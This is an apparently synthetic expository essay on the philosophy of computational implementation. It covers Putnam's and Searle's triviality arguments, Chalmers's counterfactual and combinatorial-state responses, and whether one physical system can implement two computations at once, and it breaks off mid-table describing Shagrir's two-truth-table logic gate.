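# When one physical system implements two independent computations at once

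## Implementation as a mapping, and the arguments that it is trivial

Computational implementation is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation that the system carries out. Mathematicians treat a Turing machine, a sorting algorithm or a logic gate as a collection of states and rules, and the theorems about it hold whether or not anybody builds one. But engineers say that a physical object such as a laptop runs a sorting algorithm, and neuroscientists say that the visual system computes depth from the difference between the two eyes' images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls the question of what makes such statements true the problem of computational implementation, and connects it to the question of what a calculator has that a rock lacks.

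The problem gets harder when more than one computation fits the same system. A computer that plays music while it checks a letter for spelling mistakes is clearly doing two things. In other cases, two people are describing a single process differently. Telling these cases apart requires a definition of implementation, and the most natural definition has a well-known weakness. *Computation, implementation, cognition* (Shagrir, 2012) summarises the claim by the American philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost every physical system implements every finite computation. If they were right, there would be little point in asking whether a system runs one computation or two.

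### The simple mapping account

An AND gate is one of the simplest computations. It has two inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The definition doesn't mention voltage. To build an AND gate, an engineer finds a device with two input wires and an output wire, counts anything below 5 volts as 0 and anything from 5 to 10 volts as 1, and checks that the device gives the right output for every pair of inputs. The engineer is grouping many physically different conditions, such as 1.2 volts and 3.7 volts, into one computational state. Pairing each group with a symbol gives a mapping, which is a rule that assigns physical states of a system to states of an abstract computation.

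Unlike a gate, a finite-state automaton has memory. It is an abstract machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them, which may depend on an input. For example, a simple automaton might have two states, 0 and 1, take no input, and switch to the other state at every step. If it starts in state 0, its sequence of states is 010101 and so on for as long as it runs.

The simple mapping account generalises what the engineer did. In Curtis-Trudel's version, from *Computation in Context*, a physical system P implements a computational model M if and only if there is a grouping of P's microscopic states into types, and a function f from those types to the states of M, such that changes in the system mirror changes in the model. That is, whenever P is in a type p1 with f(p1) = m1, and the rules of M lead from m1 to m2, P goes into a type p2 with f(p2) = m2. Grouping is hard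 to avoid because the equations of physics ascribe uncountably many states to an object, while an automaton may have only a handful, so we have to group physical states, or ignore most of them, before we can map them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock in the early morning sun whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and then T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, just as the two-state automaton would. On the simple mapping account, this is enough for the rock to implement the automaton.

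Philosophers have seriously defended this account. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, defends it as the general standard for implementation because it adds no requirement about meaning, purpose or mechanism to the mathematical theory of computation. The account's permissiveness is also useful. If a mind is a computation, and a computation needs only a suitable mapping, then a human, a Martian and a robot could all be in the same mental state with very little physical structure in common. Putnam put the account forward in papers of the 1960s and, two decades later, produced the best-known argument against it.

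### Four situations that look alike

People who say that a system runs two computations at once may mean any of four importantly different things.

Nesting is the most common case. A counter that goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0 also implements the two-state automaton from above if we track only whether the number is even or odd. The counter implements both machines, but the smaller one is only a coarse description of the larger, and the counter does nothing extra to implement it. Not every coarse description gives an automaton. If we group 0 and 1 as "low" and 2 and 3 as "high", "low" sometimes leads to "low" and sometimes to "high", so the current state doesn't determine the next. Chalmers (1996) points out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that every system implements a trivial automaton with one state, and that most implement one with two.

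One physical quantity can also be grouped in two ways, neither of which is a coarser version of the other. Suppose one engineer reads a wire as 1 when it carries more than 5 volts, and a second engineer reads it as 1 above 2.5 volts. At 3 volts, the first reads 0 and the second reads 1. Shagrir describes devices that satisfy two different truth tables under two such readings.

Nobody disputes that two computers in one room implement two computations, each in a separate part of the room's contents. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, observes that even without a network the computers interact causally to some extent, since each machine's electromagnetic emissions reach the other. With decent shielding this makes no difference to either computation, because a range of voltages counts as the same 0 or 1 and the disturbance stays inside that range.

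Two programs open on a single computer are less neatly separated. They may take turns on one processor, and Chalmers notes that under virtual memory the value of a variable may be stored in different places at different times, depending on where there is free space. The hardware therefore can't be divided into one part for each program. Most people would still say that two programs are running, and much more confidently than they would say the same of the even-and-odd reading of the counter.

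The simple mapping account requires only a suitable mapping for each computation. Such mappings exist for both computations in all four situations, so on this account the system implements both in every case.

### The pail and the wall

A triviality argument is an argument that, under a given definition of implementation, nearly every system implements nearly every computation. The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss gave the earliest one in the 1970s. He imagined a bucket of water standing in the sun and argued that, if the water's states are categorised in the right way, the bucket has the functional organisation of a human agent, meaning that its inner states lead to further inner states in the same pattern.

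Schweizer examines this argument premise by premise and finds that it needs more than the mapping. The first premise is the common-sense one that a bucket of water has no mind. Next, suppose that cognitive scientists have identified the computation fundamental to human thought, perhaps an improved version of Jerry Fodor's "language of thought", the hypothesis that thinking is the manipulation of sentence-like symbols in the brain. By the simple mapping account, some mapping connects the molecular activity in the bucket with that computation. This is odd but not contradictory. A contradiction arises only when we add the computational sufficiency thesis, Chalmers's name for the claim that implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind.

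Most defenders of computational theories of mind have challenged the mapping. Schweizer instead challenges the sufficiency thesis, arguing that no other science has anything like it. Geologists have no tidy condition for when a mass of particles counts as a tectonic plate, and on this view having a mind is likewise a matter of degree across many capacities. This reply protects a computational science of the mind from the bucket objection, but it doesn't reduce the number of computations in the bucket, and Schweizer doesn't intend it to. It therefore doesn't help determine how many computations a system is running.

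The version people quote is from Searle (2002), *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address first published in 1990. Searle contrasts computers with carburettors. A carburettor is defined by a physical effect that it produces, so nobody proposes to make one out of pigeons. But philosophers have proposed making computers out of pigeons, or out of cats and mice and cheese, because a computer needs only something to which one can assign 0s and 1s. Searle objects that this puts no limit on what counts as a computer. If assignment is enough, the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

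Searle offered no proof of this. Schweizer credits one to Jack Copeland, who noted in 1996 that it is essentially an objection raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Curtis-Trudel gives the modern form. A one-to-one function f pairs the members of a set of physical state-types with the model's states, which are equal in number. Physical state s1 is then defined to lead to s2 exactly when the model's rules lead from f(s1) to f(s2). The resulting structure must have the same shape as the model, and the only fact about the wall it uses is how many states the wall has.

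This argument only defines a transition from s1 to s2, however. The simple mapping account requires that the wall actually go from s1 to s2, and counting the wall's states does not establish that it does. Closing this gap requires choosing the state-types according to the system's actual behavior, as Putnam's construction does.

Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation, with requirements about the causal relations among program states, could probably rule out his example of a wall running WordStar. He believed his main point would still hold: "Computational states are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics." Chalmers grants a weak form of this. Most systems implement several automata, so an observer chooses which description to use, but the observer does not decide whether that description is true of the system.

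Curtis-Trudel makes a related point with an example from Gottlob Frege, the nineteenth-century logician. Someone asked for "the number" of a pile of playing cards can't answer without knowing whether to count cards or packs. The pile is fifty-two cards and also one pack, but nobody infers from this that counting is trivial. The comparison seems right as far as it goes, and it illustrates a harmless double description, since both numbers are correct and there is still only one pile. But a person who counts cards chooses the unit beforehand, while in the triviality arguments the theorist chooses it afterwards to get the wanted number. Curtis-Trudel's position therefore depends on there being non-arbitrary grounds for grouping a system's states one way rather than another.

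### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam presented his argument as a theorem that every ordinary open system realises (his word for "implements") every abstract finite automaton. A system is open if outside influences reach it. Putnam starts with automata that have no inputs or outputs.

Putnam makes two physical assumptions. The first, the Principle of Noncyclical Behaviour, is that an ordinary system is never in the same maximal state twice, where a maximal state is the system's complete physical condition. Putnam argues that electromagnetic or gravitational radiation from some natural clock always reaches the system and leaves it slightly different from before. Chalmers suspects that signals from several sources might sometimes cancel out, but he does not contest the principle, because the theorem would be worrying enough even if it applied only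 to systems that never repeat a state. The second assumption, the Principle of Physical Continuity, has a smaller role in the argument.

Now take a rock, and let its maximal states at one-minute intervals from 12:00 to 12:06 be S0, S1, S2, S3, S4, S5 and S6. (This is Shagrir's slightly simplified version. Putnam's own states are regions that contain every maximal state the rock passes through during a given minute, which takes care of the moments in between.) The target is the automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and so produces ABABABA. Define two new physical states, with ∨ for "or":

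a = S0 ∨ S2 ∨ S4 ∨ S6

b = S1 ∨ S3 ∨ S5

The rock is in state a at 12:00, in b at 12:01, in a again at 12:02, and so on to the end. If we map a to A and b to B, the rock has gone through ABABABA. This mapping depends on the noncyclical principle. If the rock had returned at 12:03 to exactly its condition at 12:00, S3 and S0 would be the same state, which would have to count as both A and B.

Putnam uses continuity to argue that the rock's being in state a causes it to be in state b, which a mere succession of states would not show. He argues that someone with unlimited mathematical ability who knew that the rock was in a at a certain moment, and what was acting on it from outside at that moment, could use continuity to work out its maximal state. From that state, the laws of nature and the later outside influences, this person could work out the rest of the run. Chalmers replies, among other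 things, that if those influences had been slightly different, the rock might never have reached b.

Other objections are more common but less effective. One is that a and b are unnatural because they are arbitrary lists of unrelated conditions. Many people find this compelling, but Chalmers doubts that anybody can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support this objection. Another is that Putnam's states change their meaning with time. This is false because S0 ∨ S2 ∨ S4 ∨ S6 is a fixed set of physical conditions, and the clock times only pick out its members.

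The same construction works for any automaton without input, not only the alternating one. The theorist lists the automaton's successive states in one column and the rock's successive states in another. For each automaton state, the theorist then joins with "or" all the rock states listed beside it, so the match comes from the theorist's own pairing.

It takes very little to get from here to two computations at once. Choose as a second automaton one that cycles through three states, C, D, E and back to C. Over seven steps it produces CDECDEC, and the same seven conditions of the rock will serve for it under a new grouping:

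c = S0 ∨ S3 ∨ S6

d = S1 ∨ S4

e = S2 ∨ S5

| Time | State of the rock | Two-state automaton | Three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | S0 | A | C |
| 12:01 | S1 | B | D |
| 12:02 | S2 | A | E |
| 12:03 | S3 | B | C |
| 12:04 | S4 | A | D |
| 12:05 | S5 | B | E |
| 12:06 | S6 | A | C |

On the simple mapping account, the rock has now run both automata. Neither is a coarse version of the other, because A and B have each occurred with C, D and E by 12:05. The second automaton required no additional states or parts in the rock, and a third wouldn't either, though someone who saw only the last two columns might well take them for the records of two machines. With just two labels, there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to label the seven states, and each produces a different history.

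One could also read the last two columns together as a single automaton that cycles through the six states AC, BD, AE, BC, AD and BE. The rock implements this automaton in the same sense as it implements the two smaller ones, which are both contained in it. So the account gives no reason to say that the rock performed two computations between 12:00 and 12:06 rather than one, or to prefer either description to a purely physical one.

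### Inputs, outputs and behaviourism

For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam claimed only that any physical system with the right dependence of outputs on inputs implements the automaton, whatever goes on inside it. He did not claim that the theorem carries over intact. A theorist may group a rock's inner states at will, but inputs and outputs are often specific physical things, such as light on a retina or the movement of an arm, and a rock has no sense organs or limbs.

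The construction is nearly the same as before. Suppose a device receives a 0 or a 1 at each step and always outputs 0. An automaton also always outputs 0, but it tracks whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. If the device receives 1, 0, 1, 1, it passes through five distinct physical states, s1 to s5. Given the same inputs, the automaton would start in EVEN and then go to ODD, ODD, EVEN, ODD. If we define EVEN as s1 ∨ s4 and ODD as s2 ∨ s3 ∨ s5, then the device has tracked the parity of the 1s, even if its inner states do not depend on its inputs at all. Chalmers gives another example, in which one machine outputs zero for every number it receives, and a second tests each number for primality and then outputs zero either way. By Putnam's reasoning, the first machine implements the second.

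Putnam concluded from this that functionalism would imply behaviourism. Functionalism is the view that to have a mental state is to have a certain functional organisation, which in the computational form of the view is an automaton. Behaviourism is the older view that to have a mental state is just to have certain dispositions to behave. Functionalists thought they had improved on behaviourism because they considered what happens between input and output, and so could say that two creatures with the same behaviour might differ in mind. If every system with the right behaviour implements every automaton that would produce that behaviour, functionalists can no longer say this, because the two creatures implement the same automata.

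Chalmers adds a second argument for the same conclusion, and this one needs no strange groupings. By a standard theorem of automata theory, any two finite-state automata with the same input-output behaviour both implement a common simpler automaton with that behaviour. For the idle machine and the prime-tester, this is a one-state automaton that outputs 0. Suppose that when a system implements both a simple automaton and a more elaborate version of it, and either would suffice for the system's behaviour, its mental properties come from the simple one. Then any two systems with the same behaviour have the same mental properties. To resist this conclusion, a functionalist must either reject that assumption or stop treating finite-state automata as the basis of mind. This argument seems in some ways more uncomfortable than the first, because it relies on ordinary nested groupings, like odd and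 even in the counter, which hardly anyone wants to forbid.

### What depends on the answer

Most of the literature is about minds, and there the triviality arguments raise two worries that are easily confused. The first is that a rock has the same organisation as I do and therefore, by the sufficiency thesis, has a mind. The second, which Shagrir distinguishes from the first, is that my brain implements countless organisations besides the one I think of as mine, each sufficient for a mind, so it should host all possible minds at once. An account that rules out minds in rocks does not automatically rule out the extra minds in a brain.

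Not everyone thinks it absurd for one object to have more than one mind. Chalmers expects that a sufficiently powerful computer running two complex AI programs could have two minds, and suggests ascribing a mind to the pair of a system and the automaton it implements, rather than to the system alone. That seems reasonable for two programs, but Pruss describes a case in which the count goes wrong. A mind A, made of interacting components, has a perfect duplicate A* far away. Each component of a third system consists of one component of A together with its twin in A*. The joint component is in a given state when both twins are in that state. If the twins ever differ, the joint component counts as broken and the whole third system counts as dead. Duplicates in matching surroundings never differ, so the third system has the same organisation and history as A. A functionalist should then count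 three minds, although there are plainly only two.

Pruss concludes that standard functionalism is false. He argues that it does not help to object that the third system is scattered in space, because a computer that emulates another may spread the state of one component over several memory chips, and functionalists accept such emulations. However, his argument depends heavily on the "broken" state. If the twins stopped matching, one would ordinarily say that the proposed grouping was a bad one. Under Pruss's definition, a third mind has died instead, so nothing the duplicates could do would count as evidence that it had never existed. Part of the dispute is whether a definition of implementation should allow that.

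If the triviality arguments succeed, they threaten explanations and predictions about ordinary computers as well as claims about minds. Curtis-Trudel asks why a certain laptop takes time proportional to n² to sort a list of n digits. The natural explanation is that it runs selection sort, and that with mergesort it would have taken time proportional to n log n. This explanation contrasts the algorithm the laptop implements with one it doesn't, so it fails if the laptop implements every sorting algorithm at once. Similarly, knowing which path-finding algorithm a robot implements should let us predict its route through an obstacle course, but a robot that implements all of them could take any route. Explaining its route afterwards becomes too easy, because whatever route it took, some path-finding algorithm would have produced it.

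The same worry applies to trained neural networks. Nobody writes down a network's algorithm in advance, so researchers look for one after training by matching the network's internal activity to the states of a candidate algorithm. If they could have found such a match whatever the network was doing, then finding one is no evidence about how the network will behave on untried inputs.

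## Requiring the right counterfactuals and the right parts

Putnam's rock went through ABABABA once, on one morning, and the simple mapping account requires nothing more. A real two-state device would go from A to B on any morning. If it had other states, it would also be set up to go from each of those to the right next state, even on a day when it never entered them. Chalmers based his 1996 reply to Putnam on this difference. The reply requires that a system would also have behaved correctly if circumstances had been different, and it later adds a requirement about how the system's parts correspond to the computation's parts. Extra requirements like these, placed on mappings to block triviality arguments, are called non-triviality conditions.

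### Transitions that never happened

The sentence "if the rock is in state a, it goes into state b" can be true just because b happened to follow a every time that morning. Chalmers requires what he calls a strong conditional: if the system were in state a, however it got there, it would go into state b.

The rock fails this test even for the transitions it did make, since slightly different radiation, heat or vibration might have kept it from reaching b. Putnam can't easily dismiss those influences, because he relied on them to show that the rock is never in the same physical state twice.

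Putnam's method does worse with the transitions that the automaton didn't make. Consider an automaton with the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A. If it starts in A, it alternates between A and B forever. Its rules for C and D are still part of it, since somebody could have started it in C, but Putnam's method gives C and D no physical counterpart. We could label some unused conditions of the rock C and D, but we would have no reason to expect the rock to go from C to D. The rock reproduces only a trace, the list of states that an automaton passes through on one run, and many different automata share any given trace.

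Putnam had foreseen a different objection about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened. He considered whether the rock would have stayed out of b if it had not been in a. On the philosopher David Lewis's analysis, answering this means judging which other possible situations are most similar to the actual one, and Putnam thought similarity was too vague for that. Chalmers's condition needs no such judgement because, like the law of gravity, it isn't limited to situations similar to the actual one. It covers all or nearly all situations in which the system is in a.

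Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, gives an everyday example: a machine that has answered every sum correctly so far is not an adder unless it would also have correctly answered the sums nobody entered. As Sprevak notes, how much disturbance a transition has to survive probably depends on context. For example, we don't expect a laptop to keep sorting in a furnace.

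### A clock and a dial

Chalmers shows that even his strengthened definition admits far too much. He considers a system that contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that reliably goes through a long series of different states whatever happens around it, and the dial is a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock, and marks on a rock as the dial. Sprevak points out that one could also just put a wristwatch inside the system.

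Take the four-state automaton again, and suppose that the dial is in fact at 1. We label the successive clock readings A, B, A, B and so on. C and D are left over, so we use the readings that the clock would have gone through if the dial had been at 2:

| Clock reading | Label if the dial is at 1 | Label if the dial is at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | B | B |

Each automaton state now corresponds to a list of clock-and-dial combinations, and every strong conditional holds. If the system were in the condition labelled C, it would go into the condition labelled D, because the clock is reliable and the dial doesn't move. The last clock reading has no successor, but a clock with an unending series of states avoids this problem. The method works for any finite-state automaton without input, so any system with a clock and a dial implements all such automata at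 once.

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs were the wrong thing to look for. In these automata, each state has exactly one successor, so the whole machine consists of a few chains of states that end in loops, and even a wind-up toy has that much structure. An automaton with inputs can branch, so a system that implements it must also be able to respond correctly to inputs it never received. A clock does not meet this requirement because it does the same thing whatever the input.

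But a device that records its inputs can satisfy the strong conditionals. Suppose the last section's device, which always outputs 0, also keeps a list of its inputs, and consider the automaton that tracks the parity of the 1s it receives. After 1, 0, 1, 1, the device holds the string 1011. If we map every string with an even number of 1s to EVEN and every other string to ODD, the mapping satisfies the conditionals for all possible inputs, including ones the device never receives. Chalmers calls such a recorder an input memory, and proves that a system with an input memory and a dial implements every finite-state automaton whose outputs depend on its inputs in the same way as the system's do. The device therefore also implements the prime-tester from the last section.

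Chalmers considers the objection that the recorder's states shouldn't count because they have no effect on the output. A rule that excluded the recorder for this reason might exclude genuine prime-testers too, since the prime-tester's calculations have no effect on its output either.

Even so, the counterfactual conditions rule out a great many automata when the set of physical states is fixed. Suppose a device has ten states and two inputs, and we decide beforehand which physical events count as which input. The transition table of a ten-state automaton with two inputs has twenty entries, and each entry can be any of ten states, so there are 10²⁰ such automata. A mapping from the device onto one of them must pair the states one to one, so there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible mappings, and for each mapping the device's own transitions determine the table. The device can therefore implement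 at most about one in 28 trillion of these automata, and those it does implement are all the same machine with the states renamed.

The device may also implement smaller automata, so someone who wants a definition to allow only one computation per system will not be satisfied. That demand seems too strict, given how ordinary the nested counter in the last section was. The more serious limitation is that the count assumes a fixed number of physical states, so it does not apply to an input memory, which enters a new state for every possible history of inputs.

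### Walls with inputs and buckets with limbs

Scheutz, in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, criticizes the same weakness in a definition by Jack Copeland. Under this definition, an object computes a function if its parts can be labelled so that a formal description of a suitable machine is true of it. To exclude Searle's wall, Copeland required that nobody draw up the labels after the event and that the right counterfactuals hold. Scheutz argues that a wall can meet both requirements and still implement any finite-state automaton with inputs.

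He treats the wall's surface as where inputs arrive and its interior as where inner states occur. He divides time into intervals and labels the interior's condition during the first interval as the start state. After that, whenever the surface is labeled as input i and the interior as state q, the interior's next condition gets the label that the automaton's table gives for q and i. By Putnam's principle, neither region ever repeats a condition, so no condition needs two labels.

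The labelling must also work for inputs that did not occur. If the surface had been warmer during the third interval, the table might have required a different next state, and the interior would have had to end up in a condition with a different label. In general, this works only if different input histories leave the interior in different conditions. Perhaps heat leaves enough of a trace in bricks for that, but then the wall is an input memory, and Scheutz has found a natural example of Chalmers's construction rather than a new route to triviality. If the traces fade or merge, the labelling fails.

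Scheutz would rather not rely on counterfactuals, because philosophers disagree about their nature and he thinks a theory of implementation should stay out of that dispute. It is hard to see how it could, since calling a device a calculator implies that it would give the right answers to sums no one has tried. Scheutz concludes only that an adequate definition of implementation is still missing, not that Searle was right.

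Triviality arguments may apply even to a bucket of water, which has no eyes or limbs. In *Online Papers*, a page of notes on his own work, Godfrey-Smith describes a 2009 article that extends the older versions of these arguments, including those of Putnam and Chalmers. The article separates a control system from the layer of devices around it that turn outside events into signals and signals into movements. Functionalists usually allow that I could have had the same mind with different sense organs, so the outer layer should not determine whether a mind is present. Suppose that different disturbances leave different traces in the water, and that we group those traces, using very long "or" lists, so that the groups follow one another as my inner states do. Somebody could in principle attach a layer that reads the water's condition and moves a set of limbs accordingly, so the bucket as it stands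 would lack only the outer layer.

The natural reply is that the attached layer would be wholly responsible for the machine's behaviour. It would have to detect an enormous number of conditions of the water and respond to each as its group required, so its builder would have built the grouping into it. I think this reply is right about the assembled machine, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the grouping before anyone attaches the layer. Godfrey-Smith thinks functionalists can resist the argument only by giving up some of the independence they claim for functional descriptions. They would have to say something about what the physical conditions in one group have in common, but Chalmers, as we saw, doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groups.

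### States made of parts

Chalmers instead switches to a different kind of automaton, the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of component states. For a row of three lamps, the list [1, 0, 1] means that the first and third are on. Each component has a rule that gives its next value from the whole previous list and any inputs, though in many machines only a few neighbouring components matter. A Turing machine fits this format if one entry stands for the state of its head and the others for the squares of its tape.

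On paper this changes little. Three lamps have eight combinations, and we could simply give the eight combinations eight names and have an ordinary finite-state automaton. Sprevak shows how to do it for any finite list of whole numbers S₁, S₂, ..., Sₙ by coding the list as

2^S₁ × 3^S₂ × 5^S₃ × ...

with one prime number for each component. The list [1, 2, 1] becomes 2 × 9 × 5 = 90, and no other list of three gives 90. The states and transitions are the same as before.

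To implement a combinatorial automaton, Chalmers requires a physical system to have a separate region for each component and to follow the automaton's rules for every combination of component states, including combinations that never occur. Suppose a wheel turns through positions 0 to 5 and then back to 0. We could describe it as a two-component machine by replacing its position with two numbers, the remainders on division by 2 and by 3. But both numbers depend on the position of the whole wheel, so neither has its own region. Without the condition on regions, this kind of redescription would turn any implementation of an ordinary automaton into an implementation of the corresponding combinatorial one, and using the combinatorial format would gain nothing.

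With the condition in place, a chance match becomes very unlikely. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a paper he wrote in 1993, considers an automaton with 1,000 components, each of which can take 10 values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Each state imposes one constraint on the system, and each constraint picks out one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible next states. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states satisfies them all at less than one in

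(10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰)

which is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰³. For comparison, two lamps have only four states, so the same reasoning gives one chance in 4⁴ = 256.

This calculation treats every next state as equally likely and assumes a labelling chosen in advance. A defender of triviality would search for a labelling that works, but the search makes practically no difference for a system with exactly 1,000 ten-state parts, because there are only about 10⁹¹²⁷ ways to assign parts to components and physical states to values. Searching could help only if there were far more physical states to group.

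Chalmers tries to supply the right counterfactuals by giving each part a recorder. If each part adds the input I only to its own string, the state [a, b, c] leads to [aI, bI, cI]. This fails because replacing b would not change what the first part does, although the automaton's rules will usually require that part to respond. So every part must also record all the others, and [a, b, c] must lead to [abcI, abcI, abcI]. Each string then contains the whole previous state, and a theorist can label it as the rules require. But the strings become at least three times as long at every step. After 100 steps they have grown by a factor of at least 3¹⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and the system soon becomes larger than the known universe.

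Chalmers still regards this impossible giant as a counterexample to his definition because it lacks the kind of causal structure the computation describes. He suggests requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition, or requiring that the states be causally relevant, but he doesn't work out either proposal.

Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs have trivial implementations very similar to those they were meant to exclude. Chalmers wanted these automata to describe the mind of a person cut off from all sensation. Brown also objects that the format is too powerful to represent algorithms well, since it can carry out any computation in a single step. If a new state may depend on the old one in any way, the rules can map a starting state directly to the answer without the intermediate steps.

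Godfrey-Smith has the opposite worry, that a strict reading of the requirement is too strong. Many physical conditions of a brain region may count as the same value of a component. On the strict reading, each of these conditions must work properly with every condition of every other region. Because brains age, some combinations would pair one region as it was in childhood with another as it is in old age. We have no reason to expect such a brain to work, yet the person may have kept the same functional organisation throughout. One could apply the requirement only to short periods, but any loosening restores some of the freedom Putnam exploited.

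### What counts as a separate part

Sprevak argues that having a separate region for each component is neither necessary nor sufficient for implementation. The case against necessity is strong. One machine might store different components as vibrations of different frequencies in the same material. Another might store them as pulses that travel back and forth through the same tube of mercury and differ in their timing, as in some early computer memories. To allow for virtual memory, Chalmers had already proposed a two-stage definition, in which the hardware implements a complicated automaton with fixed regions and a purely mathematical relation connects that automaton to the simpler one of interest. This seems workable for memory addresses, but the definition still has to specify which mathematical relations are allowed. Allowing too many would bring back the freedom that requiring separate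 regions was meant to remove.

To show that separate regions are not sufficient, Sprevak takes several adjoining regions of an ordinary open system. Each region is itself an open system, so by Putnam's reasoning each implements any finite-state automaton. If we treat what happens at the shared borders as inputs and outputs, and label them however we like, we can label the regions so that together they follow the rules of a combinatorial-state automaton. Sprevak adds that it is not hard to extend the result to counterfactuals, but doesn't give the steps, and I find this the least convincing part of the argument. A region would have to respond correctly if its neighbour were in any of its other states and everything else stayed the same. Most pieces of rock are not sensitive to their neighbours in this way. A piece that recorded enough about its neighbours to permit the right labels would be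 subject to the explosive growth that Chalmers describes.

Sprevak nonetheless thinks the demand for independent parts is broadly right but lacks an objective account of independence. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, proposes criteria based on information instead of location, which might allow two frequencies in one wire to count as two components.

Sprevak's other two challenges concern the definition's scope and its central relation. Chalmers holds that his format can describe any other kind of computer. Sprevak replies that rewriting a Turing machine as one long list loses the distinction between the data on the tape and the control unit that acts on them. It also loses the fact that the head must pass over every square in between to reach a distant one. We could mark these features in the list, but other architectures would need different and incompatible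 markings. This matters for counting computations because one desktop computer can satisfy a finite-state description, a combinatorial one and a Turing-machine one at the same time. Sprevak compares these to the quantum-mechanical and molecular descriptions of a cat, which differ in content but describe the same cat.

Sprevak asks what a mapping between physical and mathematical states is, and whether it commits us to the existence of mathematical objects or depends on minds. Measurement relies on mappings too, so the problem is not special to computation. Sprevak replies that it is still a problem, even if it is a general one. That is fair, but it gives no reason to think that rocks compute.

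### Machinery that does nothing

The counterfactual conditions also create a problem for computational theories of consciousness. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, considers machinery that stays idle during a run and would have acted only if something had gone differently. Suppose a machine is running a program sufficient for conscious experience, and someone wedges a block into an idle part. The block changes nothing that actually happens in the machine, but it makes one of the strong conditionals false, so the machine no longer implements the program. If the experience depended on implementing the program, the block should alter or end it without affecting any of the machine's activity, which Maudlin thinks is impossible.

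Maudlin makes the point with a simple device that sweeps once along a row of water troughs. The troughs are arranged so that its movements reproduce one run of a complicated program. The device can do nothing else, so it fails the counterfactual conditions. He then attaches spare machines, each of which would take over if a trough were not in the expected condition. None of them moves during the run, yet adding them makes the device implement the program rather than just copy one trace of it.

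It doesn't seem strange for an account of computation to require the right counterfactuals. A fire alarm with a cut wire doesn't work, even on a day without a fire. The difficulty arises when we add that experience depends on computation and also that it depends only on what is actually happening. Chalmers accepts that conditionals are part of computational organisation, and says that Maudlin's argument needs a full treatment of its own. He also points out that a videotape of his life could go through the right sequence without being a cognitive system.

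Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues against the counterfactual requirement. Bishop gives up Putnam's theorem and defends only the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. If a trace were enough for experience, rocks would again count as having experiences. Mallah defends the counterfactual requirement against such objections, partly by considering what happens to a mind when only part of a brain remains.

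In *Dispositional Implementation Solves the Superfluous Structure Problem* (2008), the philosopher Colin Klein offered a compromise that ties a computation to the dispositions of the material that is active during the run. These dispositions depend on what the material is like, just as salt is still soluble in a sealed jar that water can't enter. Blocking an idle part elsewhere doesn't change them, so it doesn't stop the computation. A drawback is that a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them. If two programs go through the same steps on every input the system can still handle and differ only on the rest, Klein's condition appears to give no reason to say that the system is running one rather than the other.

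### Passing the test twice

A rock or Searle's wall will almost certainly not implement a large combinatorial-state automaton. Philosophers still disagree about the exact conditions for implementation, and Curtis-Trudel sees no clear winner among the proposals. But the remaining counterexamples don't show that an ordinary rock implements a word processor, because they depend on built-in recorders, impossible growth or contested ideas of what counts as a part.

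The conditions apply to one mapping at a time, however, so they allow a system to satisfy them under two mappings. Chalmers accepts this. The computer on his desk was running a text editor and a clock program, and he denies that there is such a thing as "the" computation a physical object performs. He makes the same point about Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese manipulates Chinese symbols by following written rules. The person's brain implements one automaton, and the marks on the paper implement another. The brain helps cause every change in the marks, but the marks have their own states and strong conditionals.

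That case at least involves two different sets of physical parts, but the six-position wheel has only one moving part. If it reliably advances one place from any position, then grouping the positions by their remainder when divided by 2 gives the two-state automaton from Putnam's example, and grouping them by their remainder when divided by 3 gives the three-state one. Every strong conditional holds for both. The rule about separate regions doesn't exclude this, because it applies to the components of a single automaton, not to two automata in the same system. So the wheel lawfully implements both, whereas the rock's states were only labelled to fit. The devices with two truth tables that Shagrir describes raise the same difficulty for systems with inputs and outputs.

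## One device that satisfies two truth tables

Shagrir describes a device that takes inputs, unlike the six-position wheel, and that implements two computations without a theorist having to group its states after the event, as one did for Putnam's rock. The device is a logic gate, P, with two input wires and one output wire, each of which can carry from 0 to 10 volts. We can divide that range into a low band (under 2.5 volts), a middle band (2.5 to 5 volts) and a high band (5 to 10 volts). P's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle band otherwise.

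The first of the two engineers we met earlier counts only the high band as 1. Call this the strict grouping. The second uses a lenient grouping, in which the middle band counts as 1 too. With three bands on each input, there are nine pairs to check:

| Inputs to P | Output of P | Strict grouping | Lenient grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
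| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
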